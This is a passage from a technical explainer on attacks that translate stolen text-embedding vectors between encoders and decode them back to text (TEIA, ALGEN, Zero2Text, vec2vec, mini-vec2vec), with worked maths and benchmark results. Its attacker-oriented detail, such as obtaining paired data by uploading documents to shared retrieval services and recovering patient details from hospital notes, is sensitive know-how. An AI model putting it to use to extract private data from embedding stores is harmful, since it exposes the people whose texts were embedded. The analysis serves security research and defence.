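Dropping the stretch Σ leaves the best solution, W = UVᵀ. Chen and colleagues trace this result to Schönemann (1966), and researchers later used it to align word vectors from different languages. The restriction halves the number of free values, to 294,528, so fewer examples can determine the map. But W cannot correct for any real difference in shape between the two spaces, and in this basic form the vectors must have equal lengths.

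The vectors of the two imaginary encoders, A and B, differ by a quarter turn. In this example, the attacker runs A, has stolen vectors from B, and knows the texts behind two of those vectors.

| Text | Stolen vector (B) | Attacker's vector (A) |
|---|---|---|
| The dog is asleep | (−4, 3) | (3, 4) |
| The puppy is napping | (−3, 4) | (4, 3) |

1. The product SᵀT has the rows (−24, −25) and (25, 24).
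2. In its decomposition, Σ contains the stretches 49 and 1. U has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and V has the rows (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), all divided by √2.
3. Multiplying U by Vᵀ gives W, with the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). This matrix turns any vector (x, y) into (y, −x), which is a quarter turn.
4. The attacker applies W to a third stolen vector, (3, 4), whose text they don't know, and gets (4, −3). That is exactly where encoder A puts "Interest rates rose".

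With only the first pair, the attacker could not have distinguished this rotation from a reflection that also sends (−4, 3) to (3, 4). The reflection would have sent the third vector to (−4, 3), the opposite of the right answer, but the second pair rules it out. Least squares gives the same W here because the toy pairs fit perfectly. Pairs from real encoders don't, so the two solutions differ.

In 768 dimensions, a few pairs leave most directions undetermined. If there are fewer pairs than numbers in a stolen vector, SᵀS has no inverse, and many maps fit the pairs exactly. The usual remedy is the pseudoinverse, which gives the map with the smallest sum of squared entries. For a single pair (s, t), this map is W = sᵀt / ‖s‖². It turns every stolen vector, whatever its text was about, into a multiple of t, the embedding of the one text the attacker already had.

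### Three attacks that need few examples

The surrogate-encoder attack, TEIA, needs no queries. It maps the attacker's vectors into the victim's space, the reverse of the direction above. Huang and colleagues add a linear layer to an ordinary encoder and train this surrogate on leaked pairs until its output resembles the victim's vectors. It is trained both to match each vector and to reproduce the similarities between texts. They also train a second network to distinguish the victim's vectors from the surrogate's, and train the surrogate to make them harder to distinguish. The attacker can then embed any amount of public text with the surrogate and use the resulting pairs to train a decoder that generates text from vectors.

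With 8,000 leaked pairs and OpenAI's ada-002 as the victim, the attack scored 22 out of 100 on ROUGE-L for sentences from Wikipedia and 13 for news. A decoder trained on the leaked pairs alone scored 14 and 6. With 2,000 pairs, the imitation gave about half the performance of an attack with the real encoder. This rose to more than 70% with 8,000 pairs, and with 16,000 there was little difference. Starting the imitation from the same encoder as the victim's helped very little, so the attacker doesn't need to guess which encoder the victim uses.

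The clinical results are much more striking. Using 4,000 leaked pairs, Huang and colleagues attacked the first sentences of hospital notes and recovered 99% of patients' ages, 79% of diseases and 65% of items of medical history. These sentences tend to follow a pattern ("this is a 78 year-old female with a history of..."), which makes them easier to recover than most text. The three published examples are also a reason for caution, because each reconstruction is the original with one or two words replaced by synonyms, such as "woman" for "female". To get more examples from a small leak, the researchers had a language model write variants of the leaked texts that changed at most two words, and such variants would look much like these reconstructions. If any test notes had close duplicates among the leaked ones, the decoder could have memorised them. The examples don't prove this happened,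 but the clinical figures should be replicated before anyone relies on them, especially because the same method did much worse on other text.

ALGEN, from Chen and colleagues, also needs no queries once the attacker has some pairs. The attacker trains a decoder once for their own encoder, on 150,000 public texts, which takes about three hours on one graphics processor. The least-squares map then brings the stolen vectors into that encoder's space. With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN scored 41 on ROUGE-L for two OpenAI encoders. The decoder scored only 54 on vectors from its own encoder, which need no translation, so most of the loss came from the decoder and only 13 points from the map. Improving the decoder, or replacing it with zero-shot inversion, might recover more text from the same 1,000 pairs.

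Text recovered with a score of 41 still has many details wrong. On an OpenAI encoder, ALGEN's F1 score was 34 for organisation names and 14 for dates. Results also depend heavily on the collection. On web passages from MS MARCO, ALGEN scored 24 for ada-002 with a decoder trained on that collection and 19 with one trained on other text.

Chen and colleagues report that a single leaked pair is enough for a partly successful attack, with a ROUGE-L of about 10, against 7 for random vectors. But a map from one pair sends every stolen vector to a multiple of the same target, so an attacker can't learn much about any particular text from it. The higher score more likely reflects wording that many texts in the collection share. The score passed 20 at about 30 pairs, which is better evidence that the map preserves content.

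Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, take a different approach, with no leaked pairs and no training. Their attacker can query the victim's encoder and makes pairs during the attack:

1. A language model proposes possible next tokens for a partial sentence, starting from nothing.
2. The attacker embeds the resulting sentences with their own encoder and sends a selection to the victim's encoder as well. Each sentence sent yields a new pair.
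3. The attacker refits the map to all the pairs so far, using W = (EᵀE + λI)⁻¹EᵀẼ, where E holds the attacker's vectors and Ẽ the victim's. The extra term λI, which makes this "ridge regression", guarantees that the inverse exists even with few pairs.
4. The map estimates where the remaining sentences would fall in the victim's space. The attacker keeps the ten that best combine plausible language with closeness to the stolen vector, and repeats the process for up to 32 tokens.

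The map improves as the guesses approach the stolen text, so it becomes accurate in the part of the embedding space near that text. On medical abstracts, its estimates for text-embedding-3-small had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 with the true vectors, compared with 0.32 for ALGEN's fixed map.

Kim and colleagues compared all three attacks on MS MARCO passages embedded with text-embedding-3-small. The last two rows of the table give ROUGE-L scores out of 100.

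| | TEIA | ALGEN | Zero2Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the victim's encoder | none | none | about 2,180 per text |
| Leaked pairs in main experiments | 8,000 | 1,000 | none |
| Developers' own tests, OpenAI encoders | 13–22 | 41 | 26 |
| Test by Kim and colleagues | 5 | 14 | 26 |

The two older attacks do far worse in the last row than in their developers' tests. Kim and colleagues gave each of them 1,000 pairs, an eighth of what TEIA normally uses, and took those pairs from general web text instead of the collection under attack. This is a fair test for an attacker who doesn't know what the stolen texts are about. It doesn't show that Zero2Text would outperform the older attacks if their 1,000 pairs came from the collection under attack, and ALGEN's results on its own collection suggest that it might not.

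Zero2Text starts again for every stolen vector, so 100 texts would take about 218,000 queries, while ALGEN can use one map for an entire database. Zero2Text also needs the kind of access that already permits vec2text and ZSinvert. Unlike vec2text, though, it needs no preparation, which makes it useful for reading a few valuable texts. For one passage about a building automation protocol, it recovered the protocol's name, BACnet, and its purpose, but the surrounding sentences differed from the original.

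### Where the pairs could come from

The partial breach that Huang and colleagues consider, for instance at a health chatbot or a job site, would also put people whose texts never leaked at risk. Once the attacker has fitted a map, it applies to every vector from the same encoder, including theirs.

An attacker could also supply the texts. Garra and colleagues point out that applications such as ChatGPT, Claude and OpenWebUI let users upload documents for the system to search. If a service embeds every customer's documents with one encoder, an attacker with an ordinary account can upload a thousand short texts. If they later obtain a copy of the database, they would need to find their own vectors in it, perhaps by an account number or file name stored alongside. Those vectors and the uploaded texts are the paired data that ALGEN needs. An insider with permission to read the vectors could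 do the same without a breach.

The attacker could also choose what the uploaded documents are about. If they suspect that the database belongs to a hospital, they can upload invented medical notes, which should reduce the mismatch that limited ALGEN in the comparison with Zero2Text. Nobody has tried this in the published experiments; Huang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both drew their pairs from research datasets. But it requires no new method, only a service that embeds strangers' documents the same way as its customers' and stores enough information to show which vectors belong to whom.

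## Translating vectors without matching pairs: vec2vec

Vec2vec, the method of Jha and colleagues, needs neither leaked pairs nor queries to the victim's encoder. The attacker has vectors u₁, …, uₙ, which an unknown encoder M₁ computed from unknown texts d₁, …, dₙ, and a different encoder, M₂. They want a function F that maps each uᵢ close to vᵢ = M₂(dᵢ), the vector that M₂ would produce for the same text. Since they never see any vᵢ, they can't measure F's error, so they can't fit F by least squares or Procrustes.

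This is harder than matching. A matching method takes two sets of vectors for the same or mostly the same texts and works out which vectors belong together. The right answer is already in the second set. An attacker's own collection won't normally contain the victim's emails, so F has to produce vectors for texts the attacker has never embedded.

### What a table of similarities determines

The task is possible because similarities within a space don't depend on its coordinates. For the three sentences of the imaginary encoders A and B, the dot products are the same in both spaces:

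| | Dog | Puppy | Interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 25 | 24 | 0 |
| Puppy | 24 | 25 | 7 |
| Interest rates | 0 | 7 | 25 |

If the rows of a matrix X are A's vectors, this table is XXᵀ, called the Gram matrix. Rotating or reflecting the vectors does not change it. If Y = XQ, where Q is a rotation or reflection, then QQᵀ is the identity matrix, so YYᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

The converse also holds, and it matters more to an attacker. If two sets of vectors have the same table, some rotation or reflection turns one set into the other. To see why, take any weighted sum of A's vectors, Σcᵢxᵢ. Its squared length is

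‖Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼ (xᵢ · xⱼ),

which depends only on the weights and the table. The same weighted sum of B's vectors therefore has the same length. A linear map that sends each of A's vectors to its counterpart in B preserves every length, and only rotations and reflections do that. Two encoders that agreed perfectly on similarities could differ only by such a map.

An attacker can even use the table to work out which vector belongs to which text. Suppose the attacker has B's three vectors but doesn't know their order. One of them has dot products of 24 and 7 with the other two. In A's table, only the puppy sentence has those two values, so this vector must be the puppy's, and the attacker can identify the other two in the same way. This works because the three similarities are all different. If they were all equal, all six ways of matching the vectors to the sentences would fit equally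 well.

In vec2vec's setting, the two collections have no texts in common, so the attacker can't pair vectors that represent the same text. The attacker can still compare the shapes of the two large clouds of vectors. If both collections contain many questions about sport and few about tax law, both clouds should be dense in the sport region and sparse in the tax law region, and those regions should lie in corresponding places.

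Researchers had already aligned the word vectors of two languages without a dictionary. *Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (2018) describes doing this either by matching the distributions of similarities within each language or by adversarial training, which vec2vec also uses. Jha and colleagues point out that those methods had an advantage because most words in one language have a counterpart in the other.

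Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, studied models that place images and captions in one space, including CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA. After subtracting each model's average vector, they found that a single rotation or reflection nearly aligned independently trained models. A map fitted only on images also aligned the captions. They needed paired images to fit it, so their experiments leave open whether the map can be found without them.

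Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found something similar inside language models. They studied steering vectors, which push a model towards a particular word when added to its internal numbers. A rotation fitted on 6,000 words carried other words' steering vectors from one model to another 92% as well as the best unrestricted linear map. The result gives an idea of how much a rotation can miss, although steering vectors are not text embeddings.

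Evidence from text encoders is more mixed. *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared the distances between pairs of texts in the spaces of a Mistral encoder and an OpenAI encoder. On one collection, the two sets of distances had a correlation above 0.8 for texts less than about 0.57 apart (a cosine above about 0.84 for vectors of length 1). At longer distances the correlation fell to nearly zero. The two encoders arrange the texts within a small neighbourhood similarly but place the neighbourhoods differently relative to each other, so no single rotation can map one whole space exactly onto the other.

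The same researchers used short distances to match vectors between collections that only partly overlap. Starting from 15 known pairs, they found over 90% of the matches in a collection of financial questions and answers. This method still requires a few pairs and some shared texts. Vec2vec uses neither, and its neural network can bend the space as well as rotate it.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its critics

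Jha and colleagues' hope that two encoders will agree rests on a broader conjecture. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks trained on different data, for different tasks and even on different media are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and as models grow they recover more of the reality that casts them.

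The argument is clearest for encoders that developers train by contrast, pulling together the vectors of items that occur together and pushing apart those that don't. Huh and colleagues show that, in an idealised world, the best such encoder satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + c,

where P(a | b) is the probability of meeting a near b, P(a) is the probability of meeting it anywhere, and c is a constant. If "umbrella" occurs in 1% of all passages but in 8% of those that mention rain, the logarithm is log 8 ≈ 2.1. The right-hand side describes the world and contains nothing about the network. Two perfect encoders would therefore end up with the same similarity table, whatever their architectures. Huh and colleagues even suggest that such convergence could let people find mappings between domains without paired data.

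The idealised world depends on the strong assumption that every observation captures the underlying event completely, so that nothing in the picture is missing from the caption. Developers also train encoders on different data, but Gupta and colleagues extend the argument to models trained on different selections from the same underlying data, as long as images and captions were filtered independently of each other.

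Huh and colleagues also measured convergence, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each item, they compared the ten nearest neighbours in a vision model with those in a language model and calculated the overlap. The overlap with vision models was greater for better language models. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

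Jha and colleagues propose the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data converge so closely that a translation between them can be learned without any matching pairs. It is narrower than the original hypothesis because it doesn't cover convergence between images and text, but it is stronger because it requires the shared structure to be usable, which an experiment can test directly.

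In 2026 several teams questioned the measurements behind the original hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. Many scores rise by chance when vectors have more numbers relative to the number of examples. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so networks with more layers have more chances of a lucky match.

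To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that images no longer matched their captions, recalculated the scores many times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The correlation with language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one widely used measure of global similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for the overlap between neighbour lists. They conclude that models are becoming more alike in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them. They describe this as a refinement of the original hypothesis, not a refutation.

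*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that agreement is only local. For each model, they built the shortest network of links that connects all the items, which depends on how the whole collection is arranged. More capable models shared more of these links, even after the correction. The trend weakened and eventually flattened out when the distances along the links also had to agree. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) favours local measures for the reason Gröger and colleagues give, but warns that overlap between neighbour lists depends on the number of items.

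*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) focuses on that dependence. Among 1,024 items, two models may have the same nearest neighbour for a picture of a car because there are hardly any other cars. Among millions, the vision model's nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between the models' lists of ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between models of the same medium remained much higher.

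Koepke and colleagues mention vec2vec among results often read as evidence of convergence, and object that such results come from restricted settings. But they mainly compared text with images or video, whereas vec2vec translates between text encoders, which agreed more in their data. Inflated scores cannot explain vec2vec's accuracy either. In the main experiments, on texts outside its training data, it ranked the right vector first among 8,192 candidates at least 82% of the time, compared with about 0.01% expected by chance.

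The hypothesis predicts that encoders will agree more as they become larger and more capable, but Jha and colleagues didn't test this. The five encoders in their main experiments all have fewer than 300 million parameters, and three of them started from BERT. Each pair of encoders also had its own separately trained model, and so its own shared space. A single space that worked for many encoders would be better evidence that the structure is universal. High top-1 accuracy is also compatible with the weaker hypothesis of Gröger and colleagues, because it doesn't require all distances to agree.

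### How vec2vec works

Vec2vec passes every vector through a shared space. Each encoder has its own input adapter (A₁ or A₂), a small network that converts its vectors into that space. A common network, T, then processes vectors from both encoders. An output adapter converts the result into the coordinates of the first encoder (B₁) or the second (B₂). The adapters allow the two encoders to produce vectors with different numbers of dimensions.

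The same parts can translate a vector or return it to where it started:

| Route | Formula |
|---|---|
| Translate from encoder 1 to encoder 2 | F₁ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁ |
| Translate from encoder 2 to encoder 1 | F₂ = B₁ ∘ T ∘ A₂ |
| Return to encoder 1 | R₁ = B₁ ∘ T ∘ A₁ |
| Return to encoder 2 | R₂ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₂ |

The symbol ∘ means that the function on its right acts first. All the parts are ordinary layered networks. Image translators usually use networks that rely on the position of each pixel, but the order of the numbers in an embedding has no spatial meaning.

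Jha and colleagues train these parts to minimize four quantities, called losses. In the formulas, x is a vector from encoder 1, y is a vector from encoder 2, and E is an average over many vectors. The vectors x and y never need to come from the same text.

**Adversarial loss.** A discriminator is an extra network that learns to tell genuine vectors from translated ones. It returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that a vector is genuine. For translations into encoder 2's space, the standard form of the loss is

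E[log D(y)] + E[log(1 − D(F₁(x)))].

Training adjusts the discriminator to increase this quantity and the translator to reduce it. If the discriminator can do no better than guess, it returns 0.5 for everything, and the translations have the same overall distribution as the genuine vectors. Vec2vec has one discriminator for each encoder's space and two more for the shared space. Training against these two moves both encoders' vectors into the same region of the shared space, so an output adapter trained on one encoder's vectors can also handle the other's.

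**Reconstruction loss.** A vector that goes into the shared space and returns to its own encoder should come back unchanged:

E‖R₁(x) − x‖² + E‖R₂(y) − y‖².

This gives each output adapter exact targets to learn from, which translation cannot provide. It also prevents the shared space from discarding information.

**Cycle-consistency loss.** A vector translated into the other space and back should also return to its starting point:

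E‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖² + E‖F₁(F₂(y)) − y‖².

A translator that sent every vector to one typical point would fail this test, because nothing could recover the originals from that point.

**Vector space preservation.** Two vectors should be as similar after translation as they were before. For a batch of B vectors from each encoder, the loss that expresses this is

(1/B²) Σᵢ Σⱼ [(xᵢ · xⱼ − F₁(xᵢ) · F₁(xⱼ))² + (yᵢ · yⱼ − F₂(yᵢ) · F₂(yⱼ))²].

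The formula in the paper instead compares the similarity of two x vectors with the similarity of two translated y vectors. This is probably a notation error, because the x and y vectors come from unrelated texts and their similarities need not match.

The toy encoders show why no single loss is enough. Suppose a translator from B to A gets the puppy right but swaps the vectors for "The dog is asleep" and "Interest rates rose". The three outputs are exactly A's three vectors, so a discriminator can't distinguish them from real ones. Translating back undoes the swap, so the cycle loss is zero. But the similarity between the dog and the puppy has changed from 24 to 7, which adds (24 − 7)² = 289 to the sum in the preservation loss.

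Suppose a different translator reverses the sign of every number. It leaves all the similarities unchanged, so the preservation loss is zero, but it puts two of the three vectors where A has none, which a discriminator would detect. Preserving similarities limits the translator to something close to a rotation or reflection. Training against the discriminators then pushes the translator toward the one that makes the two clouds coincide.

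Jha and colleagues tested the importance of the parts by removing them one at a time for translation from GTE to GTR:

| Version | Cosine | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank among 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vec2vec | 0.75 | 0.91 | 2.64 |
| No vector space preservation | 0.58 | 0.00 | 4,197 |
| No cycle consistency | 0.50 | 0.00 | 3,941 |
| Neither of these two | 0.47 | 0.00 | 3,365 |
| No discriminators in the shared space | 0.49 | 0.00 | 3,897 |
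| No tuning of training settings | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4,012 |

Every change reduced the translator to roughly chance level, though the cosines stayed far above the 0.04 for untranslated vectors. The test didn't try removing the reconstruction loss.

The table may overstate how essential each part is, because vec2vec often fails to train even with every part in place. In a separate test with unrelated encoders, only about one run in five succeeded. At that rate, if each of the five altered versions was trained once and the changes made no difference, all five would still fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Jha and colleagues write that they generally trained from several random starting points and kept the best result. If they did the same for the altered versions, the evidence that each part is essential is much stronger.

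### How accurate the translations are

For the main experiments, Jha and colleagues used Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. They embedded a million passages of 64 tokens with one encoder and a different million with the other, and trained vec2vec on the two sets. They tested it on another 65,536 texts in groups of 8,192. The table shows top-1 accuracy, with the source encoder on the left and the target encoder along the top.

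| | Granite | GTR | GTE | Stella | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite (RoBERTa) | – | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GTR (T5) | 0.99 | – | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| GTE (BERT) | 0.95 | 0.91 | – | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stella (BERT) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| E5 (BERT) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

Six of the 20 results are for encoders that share the BERT backbone, whose vectors matched almost perfectly without translation. The other 14 test translation between unrelated encoders, and they average 0.95. Untranslated vectors did no better than chance for these pairs. Optimal transport, a family of matching techniques, did only slightly better, although Jha and colleagues gave it the two encoders' vectors for the same texts and chose the best of several algorithms for each pair. The best algorithm for every unrelated pair was Gromov–Wasserstein, which directly compares similarities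 within the two spaces. Having two similar tables is evidently not enough, since a method still has to find the right match among an enormous number of possibilities.

The average cosine similarity between a translation and its true counterpart ranged from 0.74 (E5 to GTR) to 0.92 (Stella to GTE). The paper's introduction gives a maximum of 0.96, but no result in the main table is that high. A translation is usually closer to the right vector than to any other, but not very close to it.

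The same translators were less accurate on unfamiliar text. Accuracy was still between 0.53 and 1.00 on 800 tweets, but on 8,192 patient records it averaged only 0.21 across the 14 unrelated pairs. Granite to GTR was the most accurate at 0.60, while translations between GTR and E5 ranked the right record first only 1% of the time in either direction. The right record's mean rank in those translations was still about 1,000 to 1,400, compared with the 4,096 expected by chance, so they contained some information about the records. Jha and colleagues also extracted information from translated emails, tweets and patient records, a task that doesn't require identifying the exact vector.

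For related encoders, translation made the medical results worse. Matching GTE vectors to their E5 counterparts succeeded 98% of the time without translation, but only 54% of the time after it. An attacker who suspects the two encoders share a backbone should therefore try the raw vectors first.

The medical test also differs from a real theft because its translators learned from a million Wikipedia passages embedded with the source encoder. Someone who stole a hospital's database would have only medical vectors from that encoder to train on. This could help, because the translator would learn from the same vectors it has to translate. It could also hurt, because the attacker's own collection might cover different subjects, and the two sets of vectors would then be distributed differently. Jha and colleagues always trained on two halves of the same collection, so their results don't show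 which effect would be stronger.

CLIP was a harder case. Its developers trained it on images with captions, and its vectors contain 512 numbers instead of 768. Top-1 accuracy among 8,192 texts was:

| Text encoder | To CLIP | From CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Stella | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| GTR | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| E5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GTE | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Jha and colleagues don't explain why two of the encoders failed almost completely. Training often fails for unrelated encoders, so unlucky starting points could be part of the reason. The Granite translator learned only from text, but some of what it learned carried over to images. When the researchers searched 5,000 images with translated caption vectors, the right image was among the first 16 results 23% of the time, compared with 75% for CLIP's own caption vectors and 0.3% by chance.

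Only one test used a large modern encoder, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and 2,560 numbers per vector. Top-1 accuracy in groups of 1,024 candidates was 0.92 from GTE to Qwen and 0.88 in the other direction. The main experiments used 8,192 candidates, which is a harder test. The cosine from GTE to Qwen was only 0.50, far below any in the main table, but the translated vector was still usually closest to the correct match. The result suggests that differences in size and design don't prevent translation, but it covers only one pair of encoders. None of the experiments included a commercial encoder such as OpenAI's.

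### Training time, failed runs and the size of the theft

Training a vec2vec model usually took between one and seven days on a single graphics processor, depending on the hardware and the encoders. The Qwen model took 20 days on an A100, a data-centre processor. The researchers used about 176 processor-days in total. An attacker has to repeat the training for each new source encoder, but can then translate any number of that encoder's vectors.

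Many vec2vec training runs fail. Jha and colleagues trained 15 models from different random starting points for a related pair of encoders and 15 for an unrelated pair, stopping each after ten passes through the data. They counted a run as successful if its top-1 accuracy reached 80%. With the related pair, 14 runs succeeded and the other reached 72%, but only three runs succeeded with the unrelated pair. The paper gives the same two encoder names for both tests, so it isn't clear which unrelated pair was used.

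If one run in five succeeds, an attacker needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. The researchers limited each run in this test to two days, so 14 runs would take up to about 28 processor-days, which an attacker could spread over several machines. But the true success rate is very uncertain, because three successes in 15 runs are consistent with anything from about 4% to 48%. Other pairs of encoders may also behave differently.

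The attacker must also recognise a successful run. Jha and colleagues could calculate top-1 accuracy because they had embedded the test texts with both encoders, but an attacker has no true counterparts to check against. The attacker could compare the training losses of different runs, or try to recover text from the translated vectors and see whether it makes sense. A few leaked pairs would show whether a run had succeeded, even if they were too few to fit a map. Tuning the training settings, which the ablation suggests is essential, is difficult for the same reason.

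The number of stolen vectors matters too. Jha and colleagues kept a million GTR vectors for the attacker's side, since anyone can embed more text with their own encoder, and reduced the number of GTE vectors:

| Source vectors | Cosine | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank among 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 1,462 |
| 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 4.5 |
| 500,000 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 2.7 |
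| 1,000,000 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 2.7 |

Most of the improvement comes between 10,000 and 50,000 vectors. At 64 tokens per passage, 50,000 vectors represent about 2.5 million words, which a company's document store could easily exceed but one person's notes probably wouldn't. But the table doesn't reliably show how small a database must be to be safe. The mean rank with 10,000 vectors is much better than chance, so the translator had learned something, and training from another starting point might have worked better. The threshold is also specific to vec2vec, whose networks have many values to learn. Dar's linear method, mini-vec2vec, takes much less computation to train.

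## Translating vectors by matching clusters: mini-vec2vec

Dar designed mini-vec2vec to do the same job as vec2vec without training a neural network. The method finds groups of texts on similar subjects in each collection and matches them across the two collections. It then uses the matched groups to fit a single matrix W that turns source vectors into target vectors.

A matrix can do this well only if the two spaces have nearly the same shape. The similarity-table argument shows that when two encoders agree exactly, an orthogonal map (a rotation or reflection) takes one set of vectors to the other. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) extends the argument to real encoders by proving that if their dot products approximately agree, an orthogonal map can bring the two sets close together. The proof doesn't help an attacker find the map without pairs, so most of mini-vec2vec is a way of making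 artificial pairs.

### Finding landmarks in both spaces

Mini-vec2vec first subtracts each collection's average vector from all its vectors and rescales the results to length 1. In the encoders Dar used, the average makes up roughly 30% to 70% of a vector's length. Because every text shares this average, removing it makes the differences between texts easier to see.

Next, the standard k-means algorithm sorts each collection into 20 clusters. Each cluster's centre is the average of its members, and each vector belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre. A subject common in both collections, such as football, should have a cluster in each.

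The attacker doesn't know which cluster is about football in the stolen collection, so the method matches the centres by their similarities to each other. Let Sᴬ(i, j) be the cosine between centres i and j in space A, and define Sᴮ in the same way. A match π assigns each centre in A to a different centre in B, and the best one is

π* = argmax Σᵢ Σⱼ Sᴬ(i, j) · Sᴮ(π(i), π(j)).

Mathematicians call this the quadratic assignment problem. The sum is largest when pairs of centres that are close together in A correspond to pairs that are close together in B.

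Suppose each space has three clusters, numbered 1 to 3 in A and lettered a to c in B:

| Space A | Similarity | Space B | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 | a and b | 0.1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.3 | a and c | 0.8 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.1 | b and c | 0.3 |

There are six possible matches. The next table works out the score for three of them, counting each pair of clusters once.

| Match | Clusters 1 and 2 | Clusters 1 and 3 | Clusters 2 and 3 | Score |
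|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 = c, 2 = a, 3 = b | 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.74 |
| 1 = a, 2 = c, 3 = b | 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.70 |
| 1 = a, 2 = b, 3 = c | 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.35 |

The first match is the best, and the three that the table omits score between 0.25 and 0.49. The full formula counts every pair twice and adds 1 for each centre's similarity to itself. This gives 4.48 for the best match and 3.70 for the last one in the table, but doesn't change the order.

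The second match wrongly swaps clusters 1 and 2, but it scores almost as high as the best match. It scores lower only because b is more similar to c than to a. If a slightly different sample of texts made b more similar to a than to c, the wrong match would score highest.

Twenty clusters can be matched in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, too many to try. Dar instead starts from one matching and swaps two assignments at a time as long as the score improves. This search can stop before it finds the best matching, so he restarts it 30 times and keeps the best result. The clusters themselves can also turn out badly, so he repeats both the clustering and the matching 30 times.

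### From landmarks to a map

Once the centres are matched, vectors from both encoders can be described in the same way, by their cosines with the centres. Suppose a vector in A has cosines of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 with centres 1, 2 and 3, which match c, a and b in B. If a vector in B has cosines of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 with c, a and b, the two texts are probably about similar things. With 30 rounds of 20 clusters, each description contains 600 numbers. Some rounds will match clusters wrongly, but their errors differ from round to round, while the correct matches reinforce each other.

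For each source vector, mini-vec2vec finds the 50 target vectors with the most similar descriptions and averages them. The source vector and this average form an artificial pair. Each neighbour represents a different text from the source, and averaging 50 of them cancels out much of what is peculiar to each one. Solving the orthogonal Procrustes problem on these pairs then gives a first version of W. Its translations of test texts were rough, with average cosines of only 0.22 to 0.44 with their true counterparts.

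Two kinds of refinement improve it:

1. The method translates a random sample of 10,000 source vectors, averages the 50 real target vectors nearest to each translation, and fits a new orthogonal map to these pairs. It then moves W halfway towards the new map. A better map finds better neighbours, which in turn give a better map, so Dar repeats this 50 to 100 times.
2. The method sorts the source vectors into 500 clusters and translates their centres. It uses the translated centres as starting points for clustering the target vectors, so each one shifts a little towards the real data around it. The original centres and the shifted ones form new pairs, and the method updates W once more. Dar found that a second round of this made the results slightly worse.

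The average of two rotations isn't exactly a rotation, so the final W is linear but only approximately orthogonal.

### Accuracy and cost

Dar tested the method on the five encoders from the main vec2vec experiments. He took 60,000 passages from Natural Questions, held out 8,192 for testing and split the rest equally between the two encoders in each pair, about 26,000 each. The table compares his results with Jha and colleagues' published results for vec2vec.

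| | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Training vectors per encoder | 1,000,000 | about 26,000 |
| Time for one run | 1 to 7 days | under 10 minutes |
| Hardware | graphics processor | ordinary processor |
| Top-1 accuracy over 20 directions | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Worst mean rank among 8,192 | 5.19 | 1.10 |
| Runs behind each figure | best of several | average of three |

Mini-vec2vec improved most on vec2vec in the directions where vec2vec had been weak. For example, top-1 accuracy for translating E5 to GTR rose from 0.82 to 0.96. Vec2vec was clearly ahead in only one direction, Stella to GTR, with 1.00 against 0.96. Mini-vec2vec averaged 0.98 over the 14 directions between unrelated encoders, compared with 0.95 for vec2vec.

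Mini-vec2vec's lower cosines, which averaged 0.49 to 0.71 against vec2vec's 0.74 to 0.92, don't necessarily contradict this, because Dar measured his after subtracting the average vector. Leaving that vector in raises the cosine between any two texts in a space. To recover text from the translations, an attacker would have to add back the target encoder's average vector, which they could calculate from their own embeddings.

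Failures were rare and occurred only between GTR and GTE. With 20 clusters, the method often produced a worse map for this pair, so Dar used 30. Further runs from GTR to GTE still failed occasionally, with a top-1 accuracy of about 90% and a mean rank of 5 to 10. A failed vec2vec run may do no better than chance, so these failures would hinder an attacker much less. An attacker couldn't tell that 20 clusters were too few, but could use 30 from the start.

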